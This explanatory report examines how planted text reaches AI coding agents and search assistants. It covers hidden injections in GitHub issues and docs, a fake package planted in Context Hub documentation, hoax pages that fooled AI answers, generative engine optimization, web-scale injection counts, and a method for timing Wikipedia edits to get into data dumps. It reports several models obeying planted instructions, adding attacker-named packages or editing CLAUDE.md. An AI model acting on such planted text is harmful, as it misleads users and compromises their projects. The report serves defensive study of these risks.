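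Another service, Context Hub, accepts documentation through pull requests. LAP Blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* reports 240 test runs with planted documentation that named a fake software package. Claude Haiku, the smallest of the three models tested, added the package to the code every time and never warned the developer. The planted text also led models to change the project's CLAUDE.md file. Opus, a much stronger model, did so in 38% of its runs with one of the two manuals. Mickey Shmueli, who did the tests, runs a rival documentation service and so had a reason to make Context Hub look bad.

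An assistant can also install the wrong software without any planted instruction. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes Alon Hertz, one of the researchers who traced such installations to agents including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Hertz said agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth" and the people supervising them don't question the documents either. An agent following a manual can therefore install a package that an attacker controls if the manual names it.

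### How common the attacks are

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen were meant to steal passwords or other secrets, 16 to get the agent to do something else for the attacker, and eight to fake the agent's verdict on an issue. More than half addressed a particular agent that the project used.

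The count leaves out attacks that use visible text, so this search would have missed Khan's attack on Cline, which worked through an issue's title.

Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 attacks to five recent models with simulated tools. Four models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, obeyed none of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, obeyed eight (19%). When the researchers removed the HTML comments, none of the attacks worked.

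This is encouraging, but each model was tested only once on each text, and nobody adapted the texts to the models. Projects may also prefer cheap models like Luna for sorting every new issue, in which case many of the agents that strangers can reach would run on the kind of model that did worst.

### Copies that outlast a correction

When Nakibly and Babo checked the 43 attacks again on November 10, 2026, 34 were still online and unchanged. Some were in issues that maintainers had closed, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the attack. Most of the other deleted attacks disappeared because an attacker deleted their own repositories.

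Deleting planted text from the original repository wouldn't remove it from the copies. A *fork* is a copy of a repository under another account, and it stays as it was until its owner brings in later changes. A *mirror* on another site may update itself, but assistants can still read the old version there until it does. Nakibly and Babo found attacks in four READMEs, but these contained only two different texts, each appearing once in a project and once in a renamed copy of it.

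GitHub can automatically fill a new issue or pull request with text from a template that the project's maintainers wrote, including any hidden comments. After the automatic checks, 13,141 items looked like hidden messages to AI agents. In 7,890 of them, the only hidden text came from a template. Most of this text was harmless, but a planted line would spread in the same way. Correcting the template would keep the line out of future issues and pull requests but would not remove it from existing ones.

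Package websites often show a copy of the README from a particular release, and they can display it differently than GitHub does. GitHub removes styling that makes text invisible, but some package and documentation sites keep it. A sentence visible on GitHub may therefore be invisible to people on another site, while assistants can read it on both.

Shmueli's test shows how planted text can move into a developer's project. The assistant reads the false manual once and changes CLAUDE.md, and the developer saves that file with the rest of the code. Other developers' assistants then follow the changed file, even if Context Hub has since corrected the manual. Vulnerable code spreads in much the same way. Once an assistant has copied a flawed function into a new program, correcting the original example does not fix that program.

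### What reviewers catch

Text merged into a repository has at least had a chance of review, unlike text in an issue. But programmers can run tests on a new function, while a setup guide may get only a quick read for clarity. Shmueli told The Register that Context Hub's review process "appears to prioritize documentation volume over security review", as quoted by SC Media. Maintainers had merged 58 of its 97 closed pull requests, though that figure is weak evidence of how carefully they read them.

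To catch Shmueli's fake package, a reviewer would have to check that every package named in the manual exists and belongs to the right company. Software could do some of this tedious work. A model trained to spot suspicious instructions might miss the problem, since manuals normally tell developers which packages to install.

*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) introduces a test set of 500 real README files, with harmful instructions added to the setup or requirements section. It uses those sections because users are likely to carry out what they find there without hesitating.

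Reviewing every file in a repository may not reveal an attack if the harmful code is stored elsewhere. In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN security team built a repository that contained no obvious malicious code. Its ordinary-looking setup steps led Claude Code to download and run a harmful program from outside the repository, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*.

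Sometimes an agent reads a proposed code change before any person has approved it. *GitInject* (2026) describes how an outsider can add an instruction file to a pull request, and how an automated agent may then load the file as trusted guidance from the project. If the agent is reviewing the pull request, the attacker can instruct it through that file. About 30,300 workflow files on GitHub mention Anthropic's tool for running Claude automatically, though not all of them necessarily have this weakness.

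Some projects also let their agents record decisions in hidden comments. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such comments, in ten projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can post the same text, so the software has to check who posted it. The researchers didn't examine whether the software does this, and they found no attacker who had copied a project's real approval mark.

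Review by maintainers doesn't protect visitors from text that the maintainers plant themselves. In one of the two README attacks, the project's own lead developer added instructions for visitors' AI systems to buy a cryptocurrency token. A signed commit would have confirmed who made the change, but it would not have made the text any safer for those systems to read.

Attacks in READMEs are rare, but it is unclear how much review contributes to that. Nakibly and Babo found four attacks in 2 million READMEs, or two per million, compared with 0.3 per million issues, pull requests and comments. The two rates aren't directly comparable because a repository usually has one main README but may have thousands of issues. They also don't show that merged text is safer for an assistant to read.

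GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes one of GitHub's newer protections, a system that labels text by its author's role and by whether a maintainer has merged it. The labels can keep a stranger's issue away from an agent with access to private code. But if a maintainer merges a false manual after a quick look, it gets the same merged label as code that someone has tested line by line.

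## How much planted text reaches assistants through web search?

Anyone can publish a page on the open web, whereas a code repository usually has a maintainer who can refuse a change. Whether an assistant reads that page depends on its search ranking.

Search ranking filters out much of the planted text. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) repeatedly put 651 questions about American home internet service to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model with web search, and recorded its search results. The model consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. All 22,315 web addresses it cited had come up in its own searches. A planted page therefore has to rank near the top to have a good chance of being cited, which is easier when fewer good pages answer the question.

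### An invented hot-dog championship

In early 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing an article on a little-visited personal website. The article ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, cited an invented championship in South Dakota, and put Germain first. Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. According to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026), Anthropic's Claude reportedly did not present the ranking as fact.

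In On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, Germain recalled that the chatbots at first sometimes said the article might be a joke. Germain then added a statement that it was not satire, and for a while they presented the contest as real. AI answers vary from one attempt to the next, so this doesn't prove that the statement caused the change.

Google's answer eventually changed. On May 27, 2026, the host of On Point asked Google live on air who the best hot-dog-eating tech journalist was. The answer described the idea as "a deliberate internet hoax" and cited Germain. Germain said the false answer had lasted for weeks, but exactly when it changed is unclear. Germain remembers it changing soon after asking Google for comment, before the BBC story came out, but The Donut reported on February 24, after the story, that the trick still worked on AI Overviews, the AI-written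 summaries at the top of Google's results.

The correction may have applied only to hot dogs. Germain had also invented a list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the host of the Scientific American podcast searched for them in early March, Google's AI Overview described two of the imaginary officers and their routines. The hot-dog hoax was also at an unusual disadvantage because Germain had exposed it on one of the world's biggest news sites. A company that plants a false claim about its product has no reason to expose it.

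### Questions with few answers

Like Stoner with the card-game championship, Germain picked a question that almost nobody else had answered. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* noted that Google's data on searches for the topic was a flat line, which made the topic easy to dominate. If no genuine page addresses a question, a planted page can rank first in a search tool's results even if it is only a fair match.

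Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried next. She published an article claiming she had won a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this happened because the BBC story and several blog posts had by then repeated the South Dakota claim, even though the BBC story said it was false. His explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it.

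A flat line also means that hardly anyone will see the false answer. Google made this point to Germain, and OpenAI said something similar. But Germain also found companies using the method on questions that people do ask. One was a Turkish hair-transplant clinic that wanted Google to call it the best, and another was a supplement company that got an AI answer to dismiss serious health concerns about its product. These are a reporter's examples and don't show how common the practice is, but they suggest that a commercially valuable question can still have few independent pages answering it.

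Chen and Koudas have better evidence on this. Alongside the home internet questions, they tracked 55 questions about business software for architecture, engineering and construction firms, a market of small vendors. Without searching, the model behind ChatGPT named the tracked vendors in answer to only 2% to 16% of the software questions, whereas it named the large internet providers in answer to 61% to 72% of the home internet questions.

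ChatGPT relied much more on what it found when answering about software vendors than about internet providers. If it cited an outside page that named a software vendor, the odds that its answer named the vendor were 39.7 times as high. For internet providers, they were only 4.2 times as high. For example, if the chance of a mention were 2% without such a page (odds of 1 to 49), it would be about 45% with one for a software vendor and about 8% for an internet provider.

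Some of this difference may arise because pages tend to name the vendors that suit the question anyway. An attacker would still prefer the software market, and not only because of the model's limited knowledge of it. Pages on more authoritative websites got more citations in the home internet market but not in the software market, so a new website containing only a planted article would be at less of a disadvantage there.

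### Generative engine optimization

Companies have long paid for search engine optimization (SEO), which shapes pages to rank higher in search results. *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) shapes pages so that AI systems cite them. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO* and ran the first large test.

For each question, they took the top five Google results and picked one at random. A language model rewrote that page in one of nine ways, such as adding quotations or simplifying the language. GPT-3.5 then answered the question from all five pages. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of the answer a page c supplied with this formula:

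visibility(c) = Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/|S|), summed over the sentences s that cite c, divided by the total number of words in the answer.

Here |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its position and |S| is the number of sentences. The exponential term gives less weight to later sentences, since readers may not reach them. The scores for each answer are then rescaled to add up to 100%. If an answer has two sentences of equal length, the first citing page A and the second citing page B, A gets 62% and B gets 38%.

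| Change to the page | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Adding quotations | 27.2% |
| Adding statistics | 25.2% |
| Making the writing more fluent | 24.7% |
| Citing sources | 24.6% |
| Using a more authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Repeating keywords from the question | 17.7% |

The best method raised a page's share by 8 percentage points, a relative increase of 41%. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that GEO increases visibility by 40%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, rejects it as a general claim because the figure is the best result on one metric in one set-up.

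The experiment also skipped the hardest step, which is getting a rewritten page retrieved. Every page was already among the five that GPT-3.5 read, so the experiment tested only what happens after retrieval. The pages were also competing for a fixed amount of space. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the fifth-ranked page gained 115% on average and the top-ranked one lost 30%.

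### What raises citation in 2026

GEO consultants often advise companies to add a block of frequently asked questions, a summary box, an author's name or *structured data* (labels that help software interpret a page) to their pages. Chen and Koudas tested this advice on 90 days of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They compared pages across all websites, then only pages on the same website.

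| Feature | Difference in citations, across websites | Difference in citations, within a website |
|---|---|---|
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences in the right-hand column is statistically significant. The features look effective in comparisons between websites because popular websites use them more. For example, 43% of pages on the most-cited quarter of websites had an FAQ section, compared with 23% on the least-cited quarter.

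Pages that closely matched the questions people ask got more citations. A page whose title matched a question better by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between pages, got 14% more citations than others on its site. Attackers rely on the same match when they put the wording of a question into planted text.

A page that matches the question may still not be cited. For ChatGPT, all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in citations between pages on the same website, while how often and how highly the model's own search returned a page explained 32%. That search is hard to predict because the model writes about four new queries each time it gets a question. Between two runs on the same day, the wording of its queries overlapped by 2.7% and the pages it cited by 15%.

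This is compatible with the WARP tests, in which research agents kept returning to the same few pages, because a few pages can recur even when most of the list changes. The WARP agents also used Google results, while 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) cites earlier research that found similar instability in Google's own products, where repeating or slightly rewording a search changed the sources. An attacker can't assume that a page ranking well in one search tool will be retrieved by another.

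Citations also don't show everything that influenced an answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) distinguishes selecting a page as a source from using its wording, evidence or facts in the answer, and finds that AI search platforms that select many sources don't necessarily absorb much from them. In Chen and Koudas' tests, ChatGPT often consulted Reddit threads but rarely cited them. Its odds of citing a thread were 0.3 times its odds of citing another page at the same rank.

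In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand the user hadn't mentioned, none of the pages it cited named that brand. Chen and Koudas conclude that these names came from the model's training data. They have other evidence that this happens, but some of the names could instead have come from the 20 or so pages that the model consulted and didn't cite. If so, a user who checked every cited link would still miss the page the name came from.

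These results come from the small models behind the three services, and the questions were written for organizations that use the researchers' monitoring platform. Larger models or ordinary users' questions might give different results.

### Where marketing shades into deception

A company that answers its customers' questions clearly and truthfully is doing generative engine optimization (GEO), and this helps people who ask an assistant those questions. GEO advice becomes a problem when it recommends adding material that only looks like evidence.

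Aggarwal and colleagues give an example of this, perhaps unintentionally. Their model rewrote an article about robots and jobs to include "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade", and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. The example gives no source for the number. A statistic is new information, although Aggarwal and colleagues say that such edits add no substantial new information. If the model made this one up, the edit is knowledge poisoning. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* now includes verified sources, disclosure and a ban on hidden instructions in its minimum checklist for studies of generative engine optimization.

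Many companies also publish a list of the best products in their field and put their own product first. Visitors to the company's website can see who wrote the list and discount it. An assistant's answer may not make clear who wrote it, so ordinary marketing can mislead the assistant's users.

Google's spam policy covers techniques used to deceive users or manipulate its search systems, explicitly including attempts to manipulate AI responses. Its examples of hidden-text abuse include white text on a white background and text with zero opacity. Websites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to PPC Land, the wording about AI dates from May 15, 2026, and adds no new rules.

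*Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google says it was already enforcing these rules. If so, the rules didn't stop the hot-dog article. Germain found someone else using the same trick on the day the policy changed. Southern, a writer at Search Engine Journal, notes that Google hasn't said how it will enforce the policy on AI answers. Software can look for hidden text, but to catch a false product ranking in visible text, Google would have to work out that the ranking is false.

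### Counting planted instructions

The best count of planted text on the web covers instructions to AI systems, which are easier to search for than false claims. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) scanned 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

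The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on "disregard your instructions". The scan and searches of two databases of internet-connected servers produced 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, including tutorials on prompt injection. The researchers checked the matches with software and by hand, and confirmed 15,387 injections.

Of these, 12,075 were in Common Crawl, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about eight pages per million. Khodayari and colleagues also worked out who had put them there:

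| Who placed the text | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 179 |
| Contributors, such as people posting job ads | 2,124 | 17.6% | 25 |
| Users, in comments and posts | 220 | 1.8% | 81 |

About a fifth of the injections came from people other than the site's operator. Very few of all the injections were in user comments, but those appeared on more than a quarter of the affected hosts.

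Across all 15,387 cases, the most common aim was disruption (8,894 cases), usually by telling the model to produce random numbers or other nonsense. People also planted text to protect personal information or copyrighted work from AI companies (4,093) and to expose bots (3,096), for instance by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain phrase. Some cases had more than one aim. Most of the text wasn't meant to mislead assistants about the world, and much of it looks like website owners fighting back against software that copies their pages.

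Only 1,521 cases, about a tenth, were meant to improve someone's reputation, and only 13 were meant to steal data. The reputation figure overstates how many people are involved, because one website put the same demand to be treated as the authoritative source on 540 of its pages, more than a third of those cases. Across the whole collection, 54 templates covered 95% of the injections.

More than half of the injections were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. An assistant that is given only the page's text doesn't receive these injections. About 87% of all the injections were invisible to human visitors.

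### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether 100 different planted instructions worked by asking 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model got every page in four formats: plain text, HTML (the page's underlying code), the raw server response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as displayed. There were 5,200 runs in total.

Across all four formats, the small models obeyed 4.2% of the time and the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, 0.6% of the time. On plain text alone, the most dangerous format, the small models obeyed 8% of the time, while the averages for the other groups were between 2.4% and 3.4%. The 8% isn't comparable with the closed models' 0.6%, which covers all four formats.

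Plain text is probably more dangerous because it lacks the HTML code that can show a model that a sentence is inside a hidden element. Without that code, the sentence looks like any other part of the page. But errors partly explain the low rates for longer formats. About a quarter of the runs on raw responses ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model, and those runs produced no summary for the planted text to affect.

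In six cases, a model warned about an injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates apply to summaries of one page, mostly with text that nobody had adapted to the model. They don't measure how often an agent with access to email or a company's files would follow the instructions in a carefully designed attack.

### How old the text is

Khodayari and colleagues then looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which saves past versions of websites:

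| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already had an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

In the last row, two thirds of the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and an archived copy from a year earlier already had an injection in that copy. This is not the share of planted text that survives for a year, because the table covers only text that was still there in October 2025 and leaves out anything planted and removed before then.

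Most of the planted comments on a forum can be old even if moderators delete most planted comments quickly. Suppose people plant ten comments a day, and moderators delete nine of them within a day but never notice the tenth. After a year, about 97% of the planted comments still on the forum will be more than a day old, even though only 10% of all planted comments survived their first day.

When Khodayari and colleagues revisited the scanned pages in January 2026, about 34% of the injections in the visible or hidden parts of the HTML were gone. Some had been in job ads that had since expired, and a few sites may have shown the researchers' browser a different version of the page. The figure is weak evidence of how long a stranger's comment would last, because most of the injections belonged to site operators, who have no reason to delete their own instructions.

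### What a keyword scan cannot see

Khodayari and colleagues searched for a list of suspicious phrases, and they call their count a lower bound because it misses instructions in images, in most other languages and in unfamiliar wording. It would also miss a website that shows its instructions only to AI agents and gives Common Crawl a clean page. They report that 99% of the injections they found were attempts to override the model's task, but that is largely because they searched for phrases that do so.

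The number may also have grown since October 2025. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

The larger gap is knowledge poisoning. Germain's article contained no instructions for AI systems, so the scan would have missed it, as it would miss a fake restaurant review or an invented statistic in a company's blog post. A list of phrases can't identify false statements, so someone would have to sample the 1.2 billion pages and check their claims one at a time. For an obscure supplement or a new restaurant, there may be no reliable source to check against.

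## How long does planted text last, how many answers does it reach, and what does it cost?

The harm a planted text does depends on how long assistants can retrieve it and how many people ask about its topic in that time. A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

affected answers = q × D × E × M

- q is the number of relevant questions people ask each day.
- D is the number of days for which assistants can retrieve the text, or its *persistence*.
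- E is the exposure rate, the share of those questions for which an assistant receives the text.
- M is the conditional mention rate, the share of exposed answers that name what the attacker promotes.

Multiplying only q, D and E gives the text's *reach*, the number of questions that retrieve it.

D runs from when a search engine or stored index first copies the text until the last outdated copy is refreshed. Suppose someone posts a false comment on Monday morning, a search engine copies the thread that evening, and a moderator deletes the comment on Tuesday. If the search engine doesn't return until Saturday evening, D is five days, even though the comment was on the page for only one. The delay between deletion and refresh was about 42 seconds in the small Copilot test, but it could be weeks if a company rebuilds its index once a month.

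### A worked example

In the WARP tests by Zhang and colleagues, E × M was 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307 for Co-STORM with one altered page per topic. We assume that 1,000 people a day ask about the topic and that the attacker spends $12, the price Stoner paid for a web address.

| Text stays retrievable for | Questions in that time | Answers that name the product | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 83 | 26 | 46 cents |
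| 1 day | 1,000 | 307 | 4 cents |
| 60 days | 60,000 | 18,400 | 0.07 cents |

The 1,000 questions and sixty days are illustrative round numbers, not measurements. The $12 excludes the attacker's time, though a Reddit comment would cost no money.

The 0.307 rate was measured in a simulation on topics that suit the attack. The 22% rate for all 176 test questions would give about 13,300 answers in sixty days, and the 10% rate for the supplement questions would give 6,000. Even at 10%, each answer would cost the attacker only a fifth of a cent.

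The two-hour row is the least reliable. A search engine may not visit the page during those two hours, and then the text reaches nobody. If it does visit, its copy may last much longer than two hours.

### How quickly editors undo bad edits

Wikipedia keeps every version of every page, so researchers can measure how long bad text stays up. Cobb (2009), in *Study of vandalism survival times*, took 100 random articles from the English edition and looked for the latest vandalism in each. Vandals had damaged 25 of the articles, and editors had repaired 23 of those, half of them within four minutes.

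In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that editors were similarly fast over 18 months of edits from 2021 and 2022, making about half of their reverts within five minutes and 90% within a day.

In other counts, reverts took much longer. An update on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, covers 142,538 edits from January to October 2024, apparently to pages related to elections. Editors reverted 13,523 of them. Half of these reverts took more than 92 minutes, and a quarter took more than 19 hours. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) gives a median time to revert of 105 minutes for newcomers' edits that other people reverted within 48 hours.

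The gap probably reflects both the kind of edit and how each study counted. Wikimedia Phabricator also describes the stages of review: automated tools act within seconds, people who patrol recent changes within minutes, and after that a bad edit stays until somebody notices it. A swear word in a biography rarely gets past the automated tools, but a polite sentence recommending a supplement might get past both the tools and the patrollers. *Editorial governance under pressure* (2026), a study of US politicians' pages during the 2024 election, describes open misinformation as rare and subtle bias as the harder problem for reviewers.

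The longer revert times are probably more realistic for planted text than the well-known four or five minutes. All of these figures may still understate how long planted text lasts, because they leave out edits that nobody reverted.

### Hoaxes and citations that last for years

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 hoax articles on English Wikipedia, each about an invented person, place or event. Trusted editors check new articles, usually within an hour. Kumar and colleagues measured how long after that check an editor flagged the article as a hoax.

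| Time since the first check | Hoaxes not yet flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% |
| 1 day | 8% |
| 1 week | 6% |
| 1 month | 4% |
| 1 year | 1% |

A hoax that survives its first day has a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Editors find the careless hoaxes at once, so those left after a day are mostly ones that a quick check misses.

These figures cover whole articles, because Wikipedia has no label for a single false statement in an otherwise accurate article. A planted sentence could last longer than a planted article because it doesn't go through the check for new articles, or be removed sooner because it may land on a page that several editors are watching.

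In extreme cases, planted text has lasted about ten years. From 2012 to 2022, a pseudonymous editor called Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles on the Chinese Wikipedia about invented episodes in medieval Russian history, posing as a scholar of the subject and using extra accounts. Planted text can last about as long with far less work. An English article about an invented Aboriginal Australian god, Jar'Edo Wens, lasted almost ten years, though it was two sentences long, cited no sources, and had an author who was active on the site for eleven minutes. Kumar and colleagues mention that at least one nonfiction book had listed the god as real by the time anyone noticed, and deleting the article did not correct the book.

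Citations to retracted scientific papers are perhaps a better guide to how long a plausible false claim can last, because the editors who add them mostly mean well and the source looks respectable. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found 1,181 such citations on English Wikipedia. About 72% needed fixing, either because the journal retracted the paper after an editor cited it or because an editor cited an already retracted paper without a warning. These citations lasted a median of 1,344 days (3.7 years).

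The wait varied widely by subject, with a median of 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. Citations to highly cited papers took longer to fix, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. Attackers rely on the same hesitation when they invent an institutional endorsement for their claim.

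Shi and colleagues estimate that articles with uncorrected citations had received over 250 million page views by October 2024. That is small relative to Wikipedia's total traffic of about 508 million views a day, and most visitors to those articles probably never read the sentence in question. The 3.7-year figure depends on a strict definition of a correction. A warning in the reference list didn't count unless the article's main text also changed. This definition suits our purpose well, because an assistant that retrieves only one chunk of the article might not see the reference list.

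### Why averages mislead

Cobb published the raw times for the 23 repaired edits. Sixteen of them lasted less than 20 minutes, and the longest lasted about 106 days. The median is four minutes, but the average is about five days. Without the longest edit, the average falls to 14 hours.

Cobb argues that the average is meaningless for data like these. He fits a power law, in which the chance that an edit lasts longer than t is proportional to t^(−α), with α between 0.25 and 0.40. If α is 0.3, waiting ten times as long only halves the number of edits that survive. The mean of this distribution is infinite for any α of 1 or less. Real edits can't be older than Wikipedia, so their average is finite, but it tends to keep growing as researchers collect more edits and find even older ones.

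The median describes a typical edit, but it is the wrong measure for estimating harm because the number of affected answers grows with the total time that false text stays up. In Cobb's sample, one edit accounts for 89% of that total. If patrollers had instantly fixed the sixteen edits they caught fastest, they would have removed only 53 of the 171,115 minutes of vandalism. Finding the one long-lived edit a month earlier would have removed 43,200 minutes.

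Carlini and colleagues report that reverts take 2.5 hours on average, but that figure probably omits most edits that last weeks or months. If a tenth of reverts take more than a day, those alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average, which leaves almost no room for edits that last much longer.

Long-lived text might matter less if few people ask about it. The model treats q and D as independent, but planted text may be removed sooner from busy pages, because more readers could spot the mistake. Kumar and colleagues found that hoaxes with more views per day were caught somewhat sooner, but the effect was weak, and the hoaxes that lasted longest still collected the most views in total. Of the 21,218 hoaxes, 375 got more than 1,000 views each, and 24 got more than 10,000.

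### Timing an edit so that a copy catches it

When an index copies a page only periodically, how long a false sentence stays in the index depends on chance. Suppose the index copies the page every 20 days, and the sentence stays on the page for one day. There is a 1 in 20 chance that the index copies the sentence, and if it does, it keeps it for 20 days. Averaged over many such edits, a false sentence therefore spends one day in the index, the same as on the page.

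An attacker who knows when a page will be copied has a much better chance of getting text into the copy. The attacker makes the edit just before the scheduled copy, so the text is included even if an editor removes it from the page soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this *frontrunning*.

They studied the full copies, or dumps, that Wikipedia publishes for anyone to download. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to collect the live site, so people who want all of it use these dumps. For the English edition, copying began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs each worked through a block of articles in a fixed order, at almost the same speed every time. If a program reached an article six hours into the last dump, it would reach it about six hours into the next one. As a formula, the predicted copying time of article i is

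t̂ᵢ = t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where t₀ is the start of the new dump, and t₀,prev and tᵢ,prev are the start of the previous dump and the time at which it copied the article. Wikipedia published the start times. Carlini and colleagues worked out the article times by checking which edits had made it into each dump. Most of their predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

From this they estimated how many articles an attacker could poison. The attacker makes one edit to each article at time t̂ᵢ + a, where a is an adjustment that shifts all the edits earlier or later. Each edit can fail in two ways. The attacker may make it after the program has already copied the article, or an editor may revert it before the program gets there. Since the exact copying time is uncertain, the calculation uses the earliest and latest times that fit the evidence:

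A(a) = (1/N) Σ (1 − pᵢ) × 1[t̂ᵢ + a ≤ earliest copying time of article i].

N is the number of articles, and pᵢ is the probability that an editor reverts the edit before the *latest* possible copying time. The term 1[·] equals 1 if the edit comes early enough and 0 otherwise.

For example, two articles might both have a predicted time of noon, when the program actually copied one between 12:10 and 12:40 and the other between 11:40 and 12:10. An edit at noon is in time for the first article but has to last 40 minutes, which about 34% of reverted edits do. It counts as too late for the second, so A is 17%. If the attacker edits both articles at 11:30, neither edit is late. The edits have to last 70 and 40 minutes, which about 31% and 34% of reverted edits do, so A rises to about 32%. Editing much earlier lowers A again because editors have more time to revert the changes.

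Carlini and colleagues tried many values of a on the real data, and the best one gave 0.065. The claim that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia comes from this result.

The figure looks low given the revert times Carlini and colleagues report. If 10% of reverted edits last a day, an attacker who edited every article a day before it was copied into the dump should get about 10% of the edits in. They call their estimate conservative, and it seems to be, though it isn't clear what explains the gap.

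In another way the 6.5% is too high, because nobody could edit millions of articles in a day without hitting Wikipedia's rate limits and getting banned. It makes more sense as the chance that a single timed edit succeeds. An attacker who cared about one article could try again before every dump. With 24 dumps a year and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.935²⁴, or about 80%, if nobody blocked the attacker or protected the page first.

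Smaller editions were often easier targets, because their dumps finish faster and their timing is more predictable. Of the 35 other languages that Carlini and colleagues tested, 22 had a higher rate than English. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

One false sentence can be enough to change an answer in a retrieval system, but it is a tiny part of the data a model is trained on. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) made small models favor chosen products or repeat chosen falsehoods, and the effect survived the later training that turned the models into chatbots. To do this, they had to poison 0.1% of the training data, which is a billion tokens out of every trillion.

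The 6.5% also applies to retrieval if an operator builds a stored index from these dumps, loads each one without checking for later reverts, and keeps it until the next one arrives. A sentence in the dump of the 1st would then stay in the index until about the 20th. At 1,000 questions a day and the WARP rates, it would reach about 5,800 answers in those 19 days, compared with 13 in the single hour it might have spent on the live page. The WARP rates come from web search, so the rates for a stored index could be higher or lower.

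The estimate doesn't apply to assistants that search the live web, or to operators who update their index whenever a page changes. Companies also rarely announce when they copy their sources, so an outsider would have to guess the timing.

### What the attacker pays and gains

Most attempts fail, which raises the cost per answer. Suppose an attacker pays $12 for each of 25 attempts and only one lasts a month, in line with the 4% of hoax articles that lasted that long. Under the earlier assumptions, that one reaches about 9,200 answers in thirty days. The attacker has then spent $300, or about 3 cents per answer, which is 25 times as much as if the first attempt had worked.

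Zhang and colleagues expect that attackers would have to post repeatedly in strictly moderated communities, while text on niche forums might last longer. If a moderator deleted the comment every day and the attacker spent ten minutes replacing it each time, sixty days of reposting would take ten hours. At $20 an hour, the labor would cost $200, or about a cent per answer, assuming the search engine picked up every new comment promptly.

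Wikipedia accounts are easy to open but harder to use in bulk. Bayer (2026), in Wikipedia's newsletter *The Signpost*, summarizes a study of more than 20 million block records from 2004 to 2024. Most of the blocks were automated and targeted open proxies, servers that hide where a user is connecting from, and these blocks have increased a lot since 2020. Someone who wants fifty accounts that look unrelated therefore has to pay for better ways to hide where they are connecting from. If one account is enough, they can register it for the purpose and abandon it afterwards, as the creators of hoax articles often did.

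Getting caught is the downside that varies most between attackers. A planted recommendation has to name the product, so the company selling it is the obvious suspect, although a competitor could have posted it to frame that company. An established bank has much more to lose from being exposed than a supplement seller who can reopen under a new name next week.

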